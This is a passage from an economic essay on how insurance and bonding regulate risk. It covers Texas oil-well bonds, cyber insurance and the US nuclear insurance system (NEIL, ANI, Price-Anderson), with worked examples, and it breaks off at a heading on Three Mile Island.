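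Starting in March 2002, each producer had to comply when its annual operating licence came up for renewal. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, which was unrelated to how safely it operated. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that had just become subject to the rule with similar ones that had not. The study's online appendix gives the share of producers that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

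| Size of producer | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule pushed out small producers and had almost no effect on whether large ones left, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. The small producers that remained reduced their output. Output among the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% when the rule reached them, but showed no clear change at renewal in the three years before or after.

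Small drillers also committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules after the law, while large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Oil prices and other industry-wide conditions would probably have affected violations in both groups, so this comparison is fairly good evidence that the bond rule mattered.

The fall in orphan wells looks steeper, from about 16 a month to about 3, but is harder to attribute to the rule. Between the five years before March 2003 and the five years after, orphan wells per lease fell by about 70% among small producers leaving the industry and by about 60% among large ones, although so few large producers left that their decline could be due to chance. Oil prices also rose in those years, which gave other firms a reason to take over old wells and could explain part of both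 declines.

Much of the improvement came from producers leaving, particularly those with bad records. Boomhower's thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), explains why a bond can work even if the insurer cannot see how carefully a producer operates. The premium acts like a tax on staying in business, so some of the riskiest firms leave, while those that remain take as much care as before. If the insurer can observe care and base the premium on it, the remaining firms improve as well.

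Bonds also create less moral hazard than ordinary liability insurance. They pay the state only after the producer goes out of business, so the producer's own assets remain at risk. A bonded producer therefore has at least as much reason to be careful as it had before, even if the insurer cannot observe how careful it is. The Texas rule very likely had a positive net regulatory effect for this reason, at least in its first years. Some of the producers that left may have been worth keeping, since an insurer's administrative costs can make a small firm's bond more expensive than the damage the firm is likely to cause.

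### Ways around the bond

A bond pays only up to the amount it guarantees. *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas, says that money from bankrupt producers' bonds covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells in fiscal 2015. Some of that spending may have gone on wells orphaned before the bond rule, so the figure is not an exact measure of the bonds' shortfall. The problem clearly persists. Mother Jones (2025) reports more than 10,000 orphan wells, apparently in Texas alone.

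Producers can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) collected data on hundreds of thousands of American well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Transferred wells produced similar amounts of oil and gas in later years but were less likely to be plugged. This longer-term pattern is discouraging because the bond rule in Texas had at first moved most of the affected production to larger firms with better records. If the buyer's bond does not rise with the cost of plugging its wells, the seller can shed the liability by selling to a firm that will never pay it.

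Some states now base the size of the required bond on the condition of the wells. Utah requires larger bonds from companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The state also limits risky operators' use of a single "blanket" bond to cover all their wells. This is feature rating by a regulator, and it would make it more expensive for a weak company to buy a nearly exhausted well.

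### Why pollution insurance in China could have the opposite effect

Chen and colleagues instead found moral hazard in their research on pollution insurance in China. This need not contradict the American studies, which made different comparisons. Michigan replaced flat-rate insurance with insurance priced by features, and Texas added a guarantee that left producers' own money at risk. Ordinary pollution insurance puts the insurer's money at risk in place of the firm's.

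The theory predicts moral hazard when a firm's premium hardly changes with its equipment or conduct, a condition that Michigan's state fund would have matched more closely than its private insurers. The firm's finances also matter, since insurance can correct weak incentives only in a firm that could not have paid for its own pollution.

These explanations would be easy to test. If pricing explains the moral hazard, it should be smaller among Chinese firms whose premiums depend closely on their equipment, and if assets explain it, it should be smaller among firms too poor to pay for the damage they might do. Without these comparisons, the Chinese finding is best read as a warning that requiring insurance is not enough to make firms safer.

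### The objections of Abraham and Schwarcz

Ben-Shahar and Logue cited the Michigan study as a striking example of insurance improving safety. Abraham and Schwarcz replied to this line of argument in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), though they do not deny that insurance sometimes reduces harm. According to Trout, critics point to insurers that fail to control moral hazard or coordinate with one another, underprice risks to win customers, and encourage policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

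Each objection challenges at least one of the five things that must be true for insurers to work as regulators. The table matches them with the evidence from fuel tanks.

| What must be true | Objection | Evidence from fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can observe care | Insurers fail to control moral hazard | Insurers could check a tank's age and material cheaply |
| Prices or terms follow what it observes | Insurers underprice risk to win customers | Premiums varied tenfold, but insurers disagreed about the same tank |
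| The firm responds | Firms tick boxes instead of becoming safer | Owners removed old tanks |
| The insurer recovers what it spends on prevention | Insurers do not coordinate | Owners paid for the new tanks |
| Lower claims mean less harm | Insurers help firms avoid liability | Owners had to report and clean up any detectable leak |

The objection about underpricing has some support even here. In 1997 one insurer charged $1,500 for a bare steel system from 1985, and another charged $3,500. Their deductibles differed too little to explain the gap. An insurer that charges too little may eventually lose out to competitors, but until then it attracts owners who want to keep old tanks.

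Safety research helps every insurer, including those that did not pay for it, so an insurer acting alone will spend too little on it. Insurers sometimes overcome this problem by funding research together. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a large laboratory, funded by the insurance industry, that tests how houses withstand hurricanes and fire. In workers' compensation, the law solves a similar problem by requiring insurers to share claims data and apply the same experience modifier to an employer's premium.

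Most of these objections do not apply to the tank example because its conditions are unusually favorable. Corrosion is slow and well understood, and one California study cited by Yin and colleagues found that more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or piping over 15 years old. An insurer could therefore predict much of the risk from the installation date. The objections are stronger where the danger changes quickly and good equipment does not guarantee good practice.

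### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and stolen data, is such a case. Insurers commonly ask applicants about security controls such as backups and extra login checks. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws its lessons from cybersecurity, that the required controls are only weakly linked to losses. If they are right, a company can meet every condition in its policy and still be little safer.

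Security controls are probably less closely linked to losses than the features of fuel tanks are. A company may add login checks to every computer but one, and a hacker can get in through that one. Unlike the groundwater around a double-walled tank, hackers also change their methods when a defense becomes common. A control may therefore have become less effective by the time an insurer has enough claims to show that it works.

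Insurance can also influence hackers. In *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020) describe how insurance may encourage outsiders to cause losses so that they can collect part of the payout. One of their examples is kidnap insurance. They cite some evidence, which they accept is not robust, that kidnappings fall when governments ban such insurance. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, could work similarly if the criminals expect insured companies to pay more.

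Siegelman and Parchomovsky argue that deductibles and required precautions are poorly suited to this problem. A deductible makes the policyholder more careful, but it does not make crime less profitable when the insurer still pays most of the ransom. Better security can protect one company while the criminals move on to another. The insurer's claims would then fall, but total harm would not.

Schwarcz and Wolff's second criticism is that lawyers limit what a company writes down to reduce its liability. A detailed report on a security failure could help the company fix the problem, but customers suing the company might use it to prove carelessness. When companies document less, insurers also have less evidence about which controls failed, which could help explain why they struggle to choose useful ones.

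This can make real security less worthwhile. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that does $10 million of harm to its customers. It would have to pay $8 million in damages if its own reports revealed carelessness, but only $4 million if there were no reports. A security improvement costing $60,000 a year would cut the chance of a breach to 9%. If the company writes reports, the improvement saves $80,000 a year in expected damages and is worth buying. If it doesn't, the improvement saves only $40,000, so neither the company nor its liability insurer has a financial reason to pay for it, even though it would spare customers $100,000 of expected harm a year.

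Some insurers outside the cyber market also show little interest in prevention. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers covering company directors against lawsuits did little to monitor how those directors ran their companies.

### Whether strict liability would help

Under strict liability, the company in the example would owe $10 million whether or not its reports showed carelessness, so hiding them would save nothing. The security improvement would be worth $100,000 a year to the company or its insurer. This is why Trout favours strict liability, and he adds that making one party solely responsible also suits regulation by insurance. The fuel tank rules came close to strict liability, because owners had to deal with any leak, however careful they had been.

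Strict liability is a good answer to the objection about legal manoeuvring, but only where the harm is hard to hide. Workers' compensation pays regardless of fault, yet employers can still gain by hiding injuries. Strict liability would likewise not help a customer who never learns that somebody stole their data, or who cannot show which company lost it. And although a cyber insurer that has to pay for every breach has more reason to prevent breaches, it does not necessarily know which controls would do so.

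## Nuclear insurers: mutual ownership, inspection and shared losses

The owner of an American nuclear plant who finds an insurer too demanding can't look for another, as a company buying cyber insurance usually can. One group of insurers sells all the liability cover for nuclear accidents, and a single company sells the property insurance that federal rules require. The plant owners jointly own that company, so each may have to help pay when another owner's reactor has an accident.

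### Factory owners who insured one another

New England mill owners tried a similar arrangement in the nineteenth century. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, had built his mill to resist fire, but his insurer would not lower his premium. In 1835, he and other manufacturers founded a mutual insurer. It inspected members' mills, expected them to meet its standards, and returned the premiums it did not need. Other "factory mutuals" followed, and the business survives as the insurer FM.

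Owning the insurer does not remove moral hazard. If 100 equal mills share their losses, an owner who lets oily rags pile up and causes a $50,000 fire pays only $500 of the loss. But the other 99 owners pay the remaining $49,500, so they have good reason to send an inspector and to expel a member who ignores the inspector's advice. They also know the trade, and any money the insurer saves comes back to them.

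The arrangement also has weaknesses. Members may hesitate to punish a colleague who could one day judge their own mills. And as with boilers, if members have few fires, that could be partly because the insurer can turn away the worst mills.

### Two insurers, an industry inspector and a regulator

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the mutual insurer owned by the plant owners. It pays for damage to a plant, for decontaminating the site, and for part of the owner's losses while an accident keeps the plant shut. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is an insurance pool, a group of insurance companies that jointly cover a risk too large for any one of them. It pays for harm to people and property outside the plant, and for some claims by workers.

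In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate plants and rate them from 1 (best) to 5. INPO is not an insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses plants and can shut them down.

The two insurers also reinsure each other. In 2019, ANI's 23 member companies kept 66% of the liability under each policy and passed 27.1% to NEIL and the rest to reinsurers abroad. A full loss under ANI's $450 million policy would therefore have cost NEIL, and through it the plant owners, about $122 million. These figures come from a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021). ANI supplied much of the draft's material on insurance. The final version is *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). ANI's members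 in turn reinsure part of NEIL's property cover, according to ANI's *Insurance*.

### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays for harm outside the plant. Congress has extended it to the end of 2065. The amounts in the table come from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

| Order of payment | Who pays | Most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | ANI, under the policy for that site | $500 million |
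| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Third | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| After that | Nobody automatically, but Congress must consider further relief | No set amount |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability for one accident. The reactor owners' payments are retrospective premiums, which an insurance scheme may demand from policyholders after a large loss. No accident has yet required them. Three Mile Island cost the pools about $71 million, well within the first layer.

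After a severe release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, because ANI's policy waives most legal defenses. The policy also covers suppliers and contractors who may have contributed to the accident, so victims can collect from one source. This is close to Trout's recommendation to hold a single party strictly liable.

The second layer spreads the cost so widely that it does little to make an owner careful at its own plant. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, ANI would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the remaining $4.5 billion, which comes to about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the failed reactor would pay no more per reactor than any other owner.

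Suppose a safety measure costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The measure saves the second layer $450,000 a year on average, but the owner of a single reactor saves less than $5,000 of that. Even a company with 20 reactors saves only about $95,000. No owner would buy the measure for this saving alone, although all of them together would gain from it. As with the factory mutuals, the other owners have a reason to insist on it, but the Price-Anderson Act does not give them a way to do so, and they depend on NEIL, INPO and the NRC for that.

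The scheme also relies on owners being able to pay. According to Hanson's draft, an owner in 2020 could owe at most $20.5 million per reactor per year for one accident, so paying the full amount would have taken seven years. If owners defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million for a single accident, enough to cover a year's payment for one reactor but not for two, and then recover the money with interest.

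The Act does not cover damage on the site itself. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site so that the owner can stabilize and decontaminate the reactor after an accident. This addresses the judgment-proof problem, since an insolvent utility might otherwise leave a contaminated reactor for taxpayers to clean up. Only NEIL currently sells this cover to plant owners.

### What one plant had at stake

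The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant southwest of Houston, filed its NEIL policies with the NRC. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Wilson, 2002) contains the policy that began in October 2001, and *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) contains the one that began in April 2014. The table compares the main property policy in each filing.

| | 2001 policy | 2014 policy |
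|---|---|---|
| Policy limit | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Standard deductible | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly premium | $1,323,600 | $4,785,000 |
| Maximum retrospective premium | 5 times the premium: $6,618,000 | 10 times the premium: $47,850,000 |
| Most the plant could pay NEIL for the year | $7,941,600 | $52,635,000 |

The premium rose to 3.6 times its earlier level and the possible retrospective premium to 7.2 times. The plant also got more cover, because the policy limit tripled and the later policy included some floods and earthquakes that the earlier one excluded. But even per dollar of cover, the possible retrospective premium was 2.4 times as large in 2014, so the owners had taken on more of one another's risk.

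NEIL's board can demand the retrospective premium to pay for losses at any member's plant. Each member pays in proportion to its ordinary premium. If South Texas accounted for 2% of the premiums, for example, NEIL could have raised about $330 million from all its members under the 2001 terms and about $2.4 billion under the 2014 terms. The 2014 amount would exceed the largest possible loss under that year's policy by $900 million.

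A member that cancels its policy after somebody else's accident still owes this bill for that policy year. Under the 2014 policy, NEIL can also ask a member to prove that it could pay, for example with a bank's letter of credit. Both terms make it harder for a financially weak member to be protected without paying its share of the losses.

The retrospective premium matters much less for South Texas's own safety. If the plant pays 2% of every call, preventing a $100 million loss of its own saves it $2 million in retrospective premiums and a $2.5 million deductible. Others would bear the remaining $95.5 million. The insurer therefore needs another way to make the plant careful, and most of the policy's safety provisions concern inspection.

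### Inspections and what happens when a plant ignores them

Four sets of inspectors may visit the same reactor.

| Inspector | How often | Standard | If the plant does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Continuously, through inspectors based at the site | Federal safety rules and the plant's license | Fines, orders or shutdown |
| INPO | About every two years | The industry's own standards of good operation | A worse rating and pressure from other operators |
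| NEIL | At any reasonable time | NEIL's loss control standards | A higher premium or deductible, or suspended cover |
| ANI | Site inspections with no published fixed interval | ANI's guidance on liability risks | Possibly a higher premium |

NEIL's powers were more detailed in the later South Texas policy than in the earlier one. In 2001, its inspectors could ask the plant to take a dangerous machine out of service or to correct poor maintenance, operating practices or staff qualifications. If the plant refused, NEIL could suspend cover for accidents that resulted from the refusal. This penalty is severe, so an insurer will hesitate to use it for a minor lapse.

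By 2014, NEIL could choose a smaller penalty than suspending cover. A plant that broke a mandatory item in NEIL's standards, called a "shall requirement", would get a letter setting out a higher premium, a higher deductible or both, which normally took effect 31 days later. NEIL could still suspend cover for the equipment concerned, or for damage that compliance would have prevented. To be paid for damage during a suspension, the plant had to show that the damage was unrelated to its failure to comply. The 2001 policy had not required this.

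A plant could ask for an exception to a requirement. If NEIL refused, the plant owed the higher premium or deductible from the original date, even if an accident happened while it was waiting for an answer, so it gained nothing by appealing just to delay repairs. The plant could also refuse to comply and give up the relevant cover. That option would be a serious weakness in an ordinary insurance market, but a nuclear plant that gave up too much cover could fall below the $1.06 billion that the NRC requires.

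The 2014 policy also lets a plant take a dispute to a panel of five employees of other members, who give a written opinion that binds neither side. Such a panel can judge technical arguments better than most courts. Its members also have conflicting interests, because strict enforcement reduces the losses they share but sets a precedent for their own plants. If the dispute continues, it goes to binding arbitration under the policy.

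NEIL's policies also draw on INPO's judgment, so NEIL's engineers don't have to find every problem themselves. Under both South Texas policies, the plant had to tell NEIL within seven days if INPO put it in category 5, the worst rating, and then pay an additional premium. If INPO suspended or canceled the operator's membership, the plant had five business days to tell NEIL. The policy ended automatically if the plant did not do so and NEIL had not heard from anyone else.

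These clauses give INPO's worst verdicts a financial penalty that INPO could not impose alone. They have less effect on an ordinary plant, because a fall from category 1 to category 4 would not trigger either clause, although NEIL could still act on its own findings. Losing INPO membership does not cancel the insurance, provided NEIL finds out. NEIL's board could cancel the policy in any case with 60 days' notice, and would presumably consider doing so.

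ANI's inspectors have different priorities because ANI pays for different losses. According to ANI's *Engineering*, ANI's staff inspect American reactors, review unusual events, and examine how plants control releases of radiation and protect workers. They also help handle liability claims. Most nuclear liability claims have come from workers or neighbors who blame ordinary operations, not major accidents, for their illness or damage. Part of ANI's work may reduce claims without reducing harm, because good records of radiation doses help ANI reject unfounded claims but do not by themselves lower anyone's dose.

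### ANI's engineering rating factor

ANI sets the basic price of a site's policy using the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment building. Size and location usually matter most. Both affect how much damage an accident could do, but an owner can hardly change either after building the plant.

ANI uses an engineering rating factor to adjust each reactor's premium according to how the plant is run. It compares the reactor's operating history, including radiation releases, regulatory record and abnormal events, with that of every other insured reactor, then gives a credit or adds a charge. This resembles experience rating, but it uses warning signs instead of past claims, which are too few to indicate much about a plant.

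The drawback is that someone must decide how much each warning sign matters. ANI has relied on its underwriters' judgment for this since its first policies.

The amount at stake is small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If the factor changed that by an illustrative 20%, the owner would gain or lose $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor whose power sells at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in that much in less than six hours. An owner who was not already trying to avoid shutdowns would be unlikely to start because of ANI's credit.

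### Refunds that depend on the whole industry

ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve fund that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. Ten years later, it returns part of the money to policyholders according to the claims experience of the whole industry. The refunds have varied widely:

| Year of premium | Paid into the reserve | Refunded ten years later | Share refunded |
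|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $53.4 million | $11.5 million | 21.5% |
| 1998 | $30.7 million | $19.2 million | 62.3% |
| 2008 | $57.6 million | $53.2 million | 92.4% |

The plan rewards the industry for having few claims but gives a single plant little reward for avoiding them. In 2017, policyholders paid $112.6 million in premiums, so a site paying $1.5 million contributed 1.3% of the total. If a $10 million claim reduced refunds by the same amount, and policyholders shared the reduction in proportion to their premiums, the site would lose about $133,000. Refunds take up to ten years to arrive, which cuts the present value of that loss to roughly $62,000 at a discount rate of 8% a year. The site would bear 0.6% of the claim's cost, compared with the 93% that the large employer in the workers' compensation example paid back.

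The plan also means that plants finance much of their own insurance. They paid about $640 million into the reserve between 2009 and 2017, and whatever remained after claims would be used before ANI's member companies had to spend their own money. The companies keep the reserve's investment income, which makes up around half of what they earn from these risks. Small claims come mainly out of future refunds, so the companies have less reason to prevent them than the size of the policy suggests. They still have a strong reason to prevent a claim large enough to empty the reserve.

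ANI has no rival, so it can spend part of the remaining 25% of premiums on engineers without risking that a customer will leave before ANI recovers the cost. But a monopoly could instead neglect prevention and charge more. Mutual ownership protects plants from this at NEIL, and the refunds provide some protection at ANI.

### Why safer plants may pay less

If insurers judge risk well, premiums should be related to other evidence of safety. Gudgel (2023) reports in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* that liability and property premiums are related to key measures of nuclear safety. This is evidence against the criticism that insurers ignore risk or set prices only to win customers, but much weaker evidence that insurers made the plants safer.

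Part of the relationship follows from how insurers set prices. ANI's engineering rating factor partly reflects a plant's record with the regulator, so it should match the NRC's assessments to some extent even if ANI's own inspectors found nothing. NEIL's extra premium for an INPO category 5 rating has the same effect. If an insurer copied the NRC's grades exactly, its ratings would correlate perfectly with them but add no information.

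Good management could also explain the relationship. A well-run plant tends to have fewer unplanned shutdowns, better NRC inspection results, a better INPO rating and lower premiums. If the owner hires a better manager, all of these could improve without any one of them causing another.

Timing could help separate the explanations. If insurers influence safety, a plant should improve after its premium goes up, and by more than similar plants that had equally bad inspections but no increase. The change in NEIL's policies offers another possible test, because plants that did not yet meet the new mandatory requirements should have improved more than plants that already did. Both tests would need care, because the NRC and INPO often respond to the same problems at the same time.

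### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still contained the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had been developing for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but it allowed Davis-Besse to keep running until February 2002.

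No accident followed, but none of the inspectors got the owner to clean and examine the lid in time. The NRC had staff at the site, INPO evaluated the plant, and insurers had the right to inspect it. The NRC deserves some credit, because its concern about cracks led to the work that uncovered the hole.

The South Texas policy, which began five months earlier, excluded corrosion of any kind but covered a separate accident that corrosion led to. If Davis-Besse's policy had similar terms, NEIL owed nothing for the ruined lid but would have faced an enormous claim if the lid had burst, so it had good reason to look for corrosion.

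The exclusion would also have made the owner pay for the damage, an arrangement that is supposed to prevent moral hazard. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the owner far more than the $5.45 million fine that the NRC later imposed. An owner who understood the danger would have cleaned the lid to avoid that loss, so the managers probably misjudged the risk. A financial penalty does little to correct a danger that nobody has recognized. Outside inspectors are most valuable in that situation, so the failure of the inspections matters more than any weakness in the premiums.

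The owner later sought payment from NEIL, and the owner's consultants argued that much of the damage had happened quickly. The NRC demanded an explanation because the owner had earlier given a different account. A policy that covers sudden accidents but not slow decay gives an owner a reason to describe the same damage differently to its insurer and its regulator.

Davis-Besse shows that several layers of inspection can miss the same visible problem, particularly if each inspector is reassured by the others' approval. One failure does not show how often these inspections succeed, because successes, such as a valve replaced on an engineer's advice, rarely become well-known case studies.

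### Crystal River 3

The insurer lost a great deal of money at Crystal River 3 in Florida. In 2009, workers cut an opening in the concrete containment building to replace the plant's steam generators, and the concrete around the opening separated into layers. The owner repaired it, but more of the wall separated in 2011 as workers tightened the steel cables inside it. Duke Energy, which had since acquired the plant, decided in 2013 to close it for good.

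NEIL paid $835 million in total, about 175 times the 2014 premium for South Texas's main property policy. The other plant owners bore much of the cost because they jointly owned NEIL. The reactor was already shut down when the concrete cracked, so the public was not harmed, and the case is a test of whether NEIL could protect property. NEIL's financial interest and right to inspect were not enough to prevent the first failure, or the second, which happened after everyone knew about the problem.

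South Texas's 2014 policy limits NEIL's payment for damage connected with certain large construction projects, the first listed being steam generator replacement, to $50 million per project. The main terms of the 2001 policy contain no such limit. NEIL may have added it because of Crystal River 3, though the policy gives no reason. Under the new limit, an $835 million loss of this kind would leave the owner to find about $785 million elsewhere.

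The cap gives the next owner a much stronger reason to plan the work carefully, but it also means NEIL insures less of the risk. NEIL could have kept the higher limit and required its own engineers to approve every stage, but the cap was cheaper and did not require NEIL to know how to cut a containment wall safely. The cap does not reduce NEIL's coverage for the cost of protecting the public after an accident.

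### How much of the improvement came from insurers

American reactors have become safer by several measures. Hanson's draft cites falling ten-year trends in events that could have led to an accident as evidence that the NRC's oversight works. But the NRC was judging its own performance, and we can't tell from the trends alone how much of the improvement was due to the NRC rather than others.

The blogger Devanney gives INPO more credit. He argues that it regulates plants far more effectively than the NRC, and that operations would not deteriorate if the NRC disappeared. He says INPO brought the worst plants closer to the best and helped to shorten refueling shutdowns, although he accepts that growing demand for electricity explains much of the rise in plants' output during the 1980s. INPO does have the advantage that its evaluators include people who run similar plants, and operators can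 speak to them more freely than to an official who may fine them.

Devanney's claim about the NRC is harder to accept, because INPO has always operated alongside the NRC. Utility executives know that the government may shut down a plant with serious problems, which probably makes them listen to INPO. Better operation also does not necessarily mean greater safety, since a plant can run more hours a year while a rare danger goes unnoticed, as happened at Davis-Besse.

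Comparing reactors before and after 1979 cannot separate the effects of insurance, INPO and regulation. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded INPO, the NRC tightened its rules and began requiring property insurance for cleanup, and owners saw how much a single accident had cost another owner. These changes affected every American reactor at about the same time. There was no group of similar plants that had INPO but no mutual insurer, or insurance but no regulator.

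The insurers' contracts add financial penalties to some judgments made by the NRC and INPO. NEIL may suspend cover when the NRC shuts a reactor or takes away its license. It charges more after INPO's worst rating, and ANI's prices reflect the plant's record with the regulator. The NRC also created much of NEIL's power by requiring insurance that only NEIL sells. NEIL's own standards and inspections probably prevent some fires and equipment failures, but there is no good estimate of how many. On this evidence, the NRC and INPO did more for reactor safety than the insurers did, and the insurers mainly reinforced their work.

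Price-Anderson also creates moral hazard, which the insurers must offset before they can improve safety on balance. Without insurance or a legal limit on its liability, a utility worth $3 billion with a single reactor could lose everything in a $20 billion accident. Under the Act, it would pay at most about $166 million towards that damage, on top of its ordinary premium. This reduces its financial incentive to prevent such an accident by about 94%, not counting the loss of the plant itself, which NEIL would partly cover.

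The limit could be well below the actual damage. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024) cites estimates of $6 billion to $57 billion for the off-site costs of severe American accidents. At the top of that range, the industry would pay 29% of the cost. The society, which represents nuclear professionals, supports the Act and argues that many companies would not have entered the industry without a limit. If that is right, the Act also increased the number of reactors that could have an accident. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of the reactors' electricity and on what would have produced it instead, and insurers consider neither in their calculations.

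## Pricing accidents that have hardly ever happened

In the United States, only one reactor of the type that utilities run today has had its core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers have charged for this risk since the 1950s. How well they can price it depends on the price's purpose, because some purposes require records of far more accidents than others.

### What insurers use accident records for

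An insurer needs accident records to set an average price, to tell safe firms from unsafe ones, and to learn which precautions work. An accurate average price keeps the insurer solvent but does not reward careful owners. To reward them, the insurer has to know how risk differs between firms or what reduces it.

Suppose each plant in an industry has a major accident once in 10,000 years on average. If accidents happen at random, an insurer could estimate that average to within roughly a factor of two after eight accidents, which would take 80,000 plant-years of operation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a precaution halves the risk, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 73 accidents. That would take nearly a million plant-years, split equally between plants with the precaution and plants without it.

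A single plant's accident record is almost useless for comparing owners. A plant with twice the average risk still has a 99.2% chance of running for 40 years without a major accident, compared with 99.6% for an average plant. In workers' compensation, a large employer can have more than a hundred injuries in three years, so the premium formula gives that employer's own record a lot of weight.

### What an accident-free record can prove

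If each plant has a yearly chance p of an accident, the chance of n plant-years without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n accident-free plant-years, an insurer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, because an accident would probably have happened by then if p were higher.

A thousand plant-years without an accident show, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 333 per plant-year. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 accident-free plant-years, or more than 300 years for America's 95 reactors. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the plants would have only a 5% chance of reaching 30,000 plant-years without an accident.

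A record with no accidents leaves insurers a wide range of defensible prices. If 100 plants run for 20 years without a $1 billion accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 in 2,000 plant-years. The record is therefore consistent with an expected loss of anything from almost nothing to $1.5 million per plant per year.

The calculation also assumes that all plants are equally risky and that the risk never changes. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the NRC, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) warned that neither was true of reactors. They counted 517 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, by early 1981, but only about 50 came from reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts. Even with no accidents, the record of these large reactors alone could not have ruled out an accident rate of 6%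 a year. Most of the data also came from young plants, so it showed little about how risk changes as a reactor ages.

### The 1972 formula for nuclear property

In late 1971, the pools that insured American nuclear property commissioned a study of how they set their rates. In *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, McClure describes the plan that a committee of five actuaries designed and that took effect in March 1972.

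The pools had collected about $47 million in premiums since 1959 and had nearly $15 million of losses. Their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums earned over the same period, was therefore about 32%. Their largest loss had been about $3.5 million, but they now sold many policies with limits of $100 million, so one accident could cost them more than twice all the premiums they had collected. The low loss ratio was therefore weaker evidence that the price was too high than it would be in most kinds of insurance.

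The actuaries split each loss at $5 million, calling the part below that amount normal and the part above it excess. Their formula was:

Modification = [An + Z × Ae + (1 − Z) × Ee] ÷ Et

- An is normal losses over the last ten years, divided by premiums for those years.
- Ae is excess losses over the last 20 years, divided by premiums for those years.
- Ee is expected excess losses as a share of premiums, initially 0.332.
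- Et is expected total losses as a share of premiums, initially 0.664. The rest of the premium pays for expenses and profit.
- Z is the credibility of the excess loss record, which the plan capped at 0.5 for the time being.

As in workers' compensation, the formula replaces much of the record of large losses with an expected figure, but here nobody could calculate that figure from experience. The actuaries assumed that half of all losses would be excess. Records of large fires suggested a smaller share, but engineers and underwriters believed that radioactive contamination made a catastrophe much more likely.

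The actuaries also used judgment to set credibility, the weight given to the pools' own loss record. Their formula was P ÷ (P + K), where P is the premiums earned over 20 years and K is $500 million. They chose K because they wanted the pools to have earned that much before the record received 50% credibility, which they expected in about 1982. Since P measures premiums, not accidents, credibility could rise for years without a single large loss.

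In McClure's sample calculation, the pools have $15 million of normal losses on $45 million of premiums over ten years, a ratio of 0.333. They have no excess losses on $48 million of premiums since they began. The credibility formula gives 0.088, for which the actuaries' table uses 0.10. The modification is then:

(0.333 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.332) ÷ 0.664 = 0.951

Every plant would get 4.9% off. McClure also tested how the formula would respond to losses in 1972:

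| Losses in 1972 | Rate for every plant, compared with the standard rate |
|---|---|
| $12 million in total, with no single loss above $5 million | 12.7% higher |
| One loss of $25 million | 0.2% lower |
| One loss of $50 million | 6.0% higher |

At a credibility of 0.10, each dollar of excess loss counts about a tenth as much as a dollar of ordinary loss, so a $50 million disaster would raise rates by less than half as much as $12 million of ordinary losses. This low weighting kept prices stable, and one disaster is weak evidence of how often disasters happen.

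The change applied equally to every plant, so it did not reward any plant for its own care. McClure explains that rating plants separately would have produced either very wide swings in their premiums or a formula that hardly responded to losses. In the $50 million test, the excess part of the loss adds about 11 percentage points to the rate, or $1.6 million in the first year for an industry paying $15 million in premiums. A plant paying 2% of the premiums would owe about $33,000 of that, whether the accident happened there or at another plant.

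### The loss at Three Mile Island

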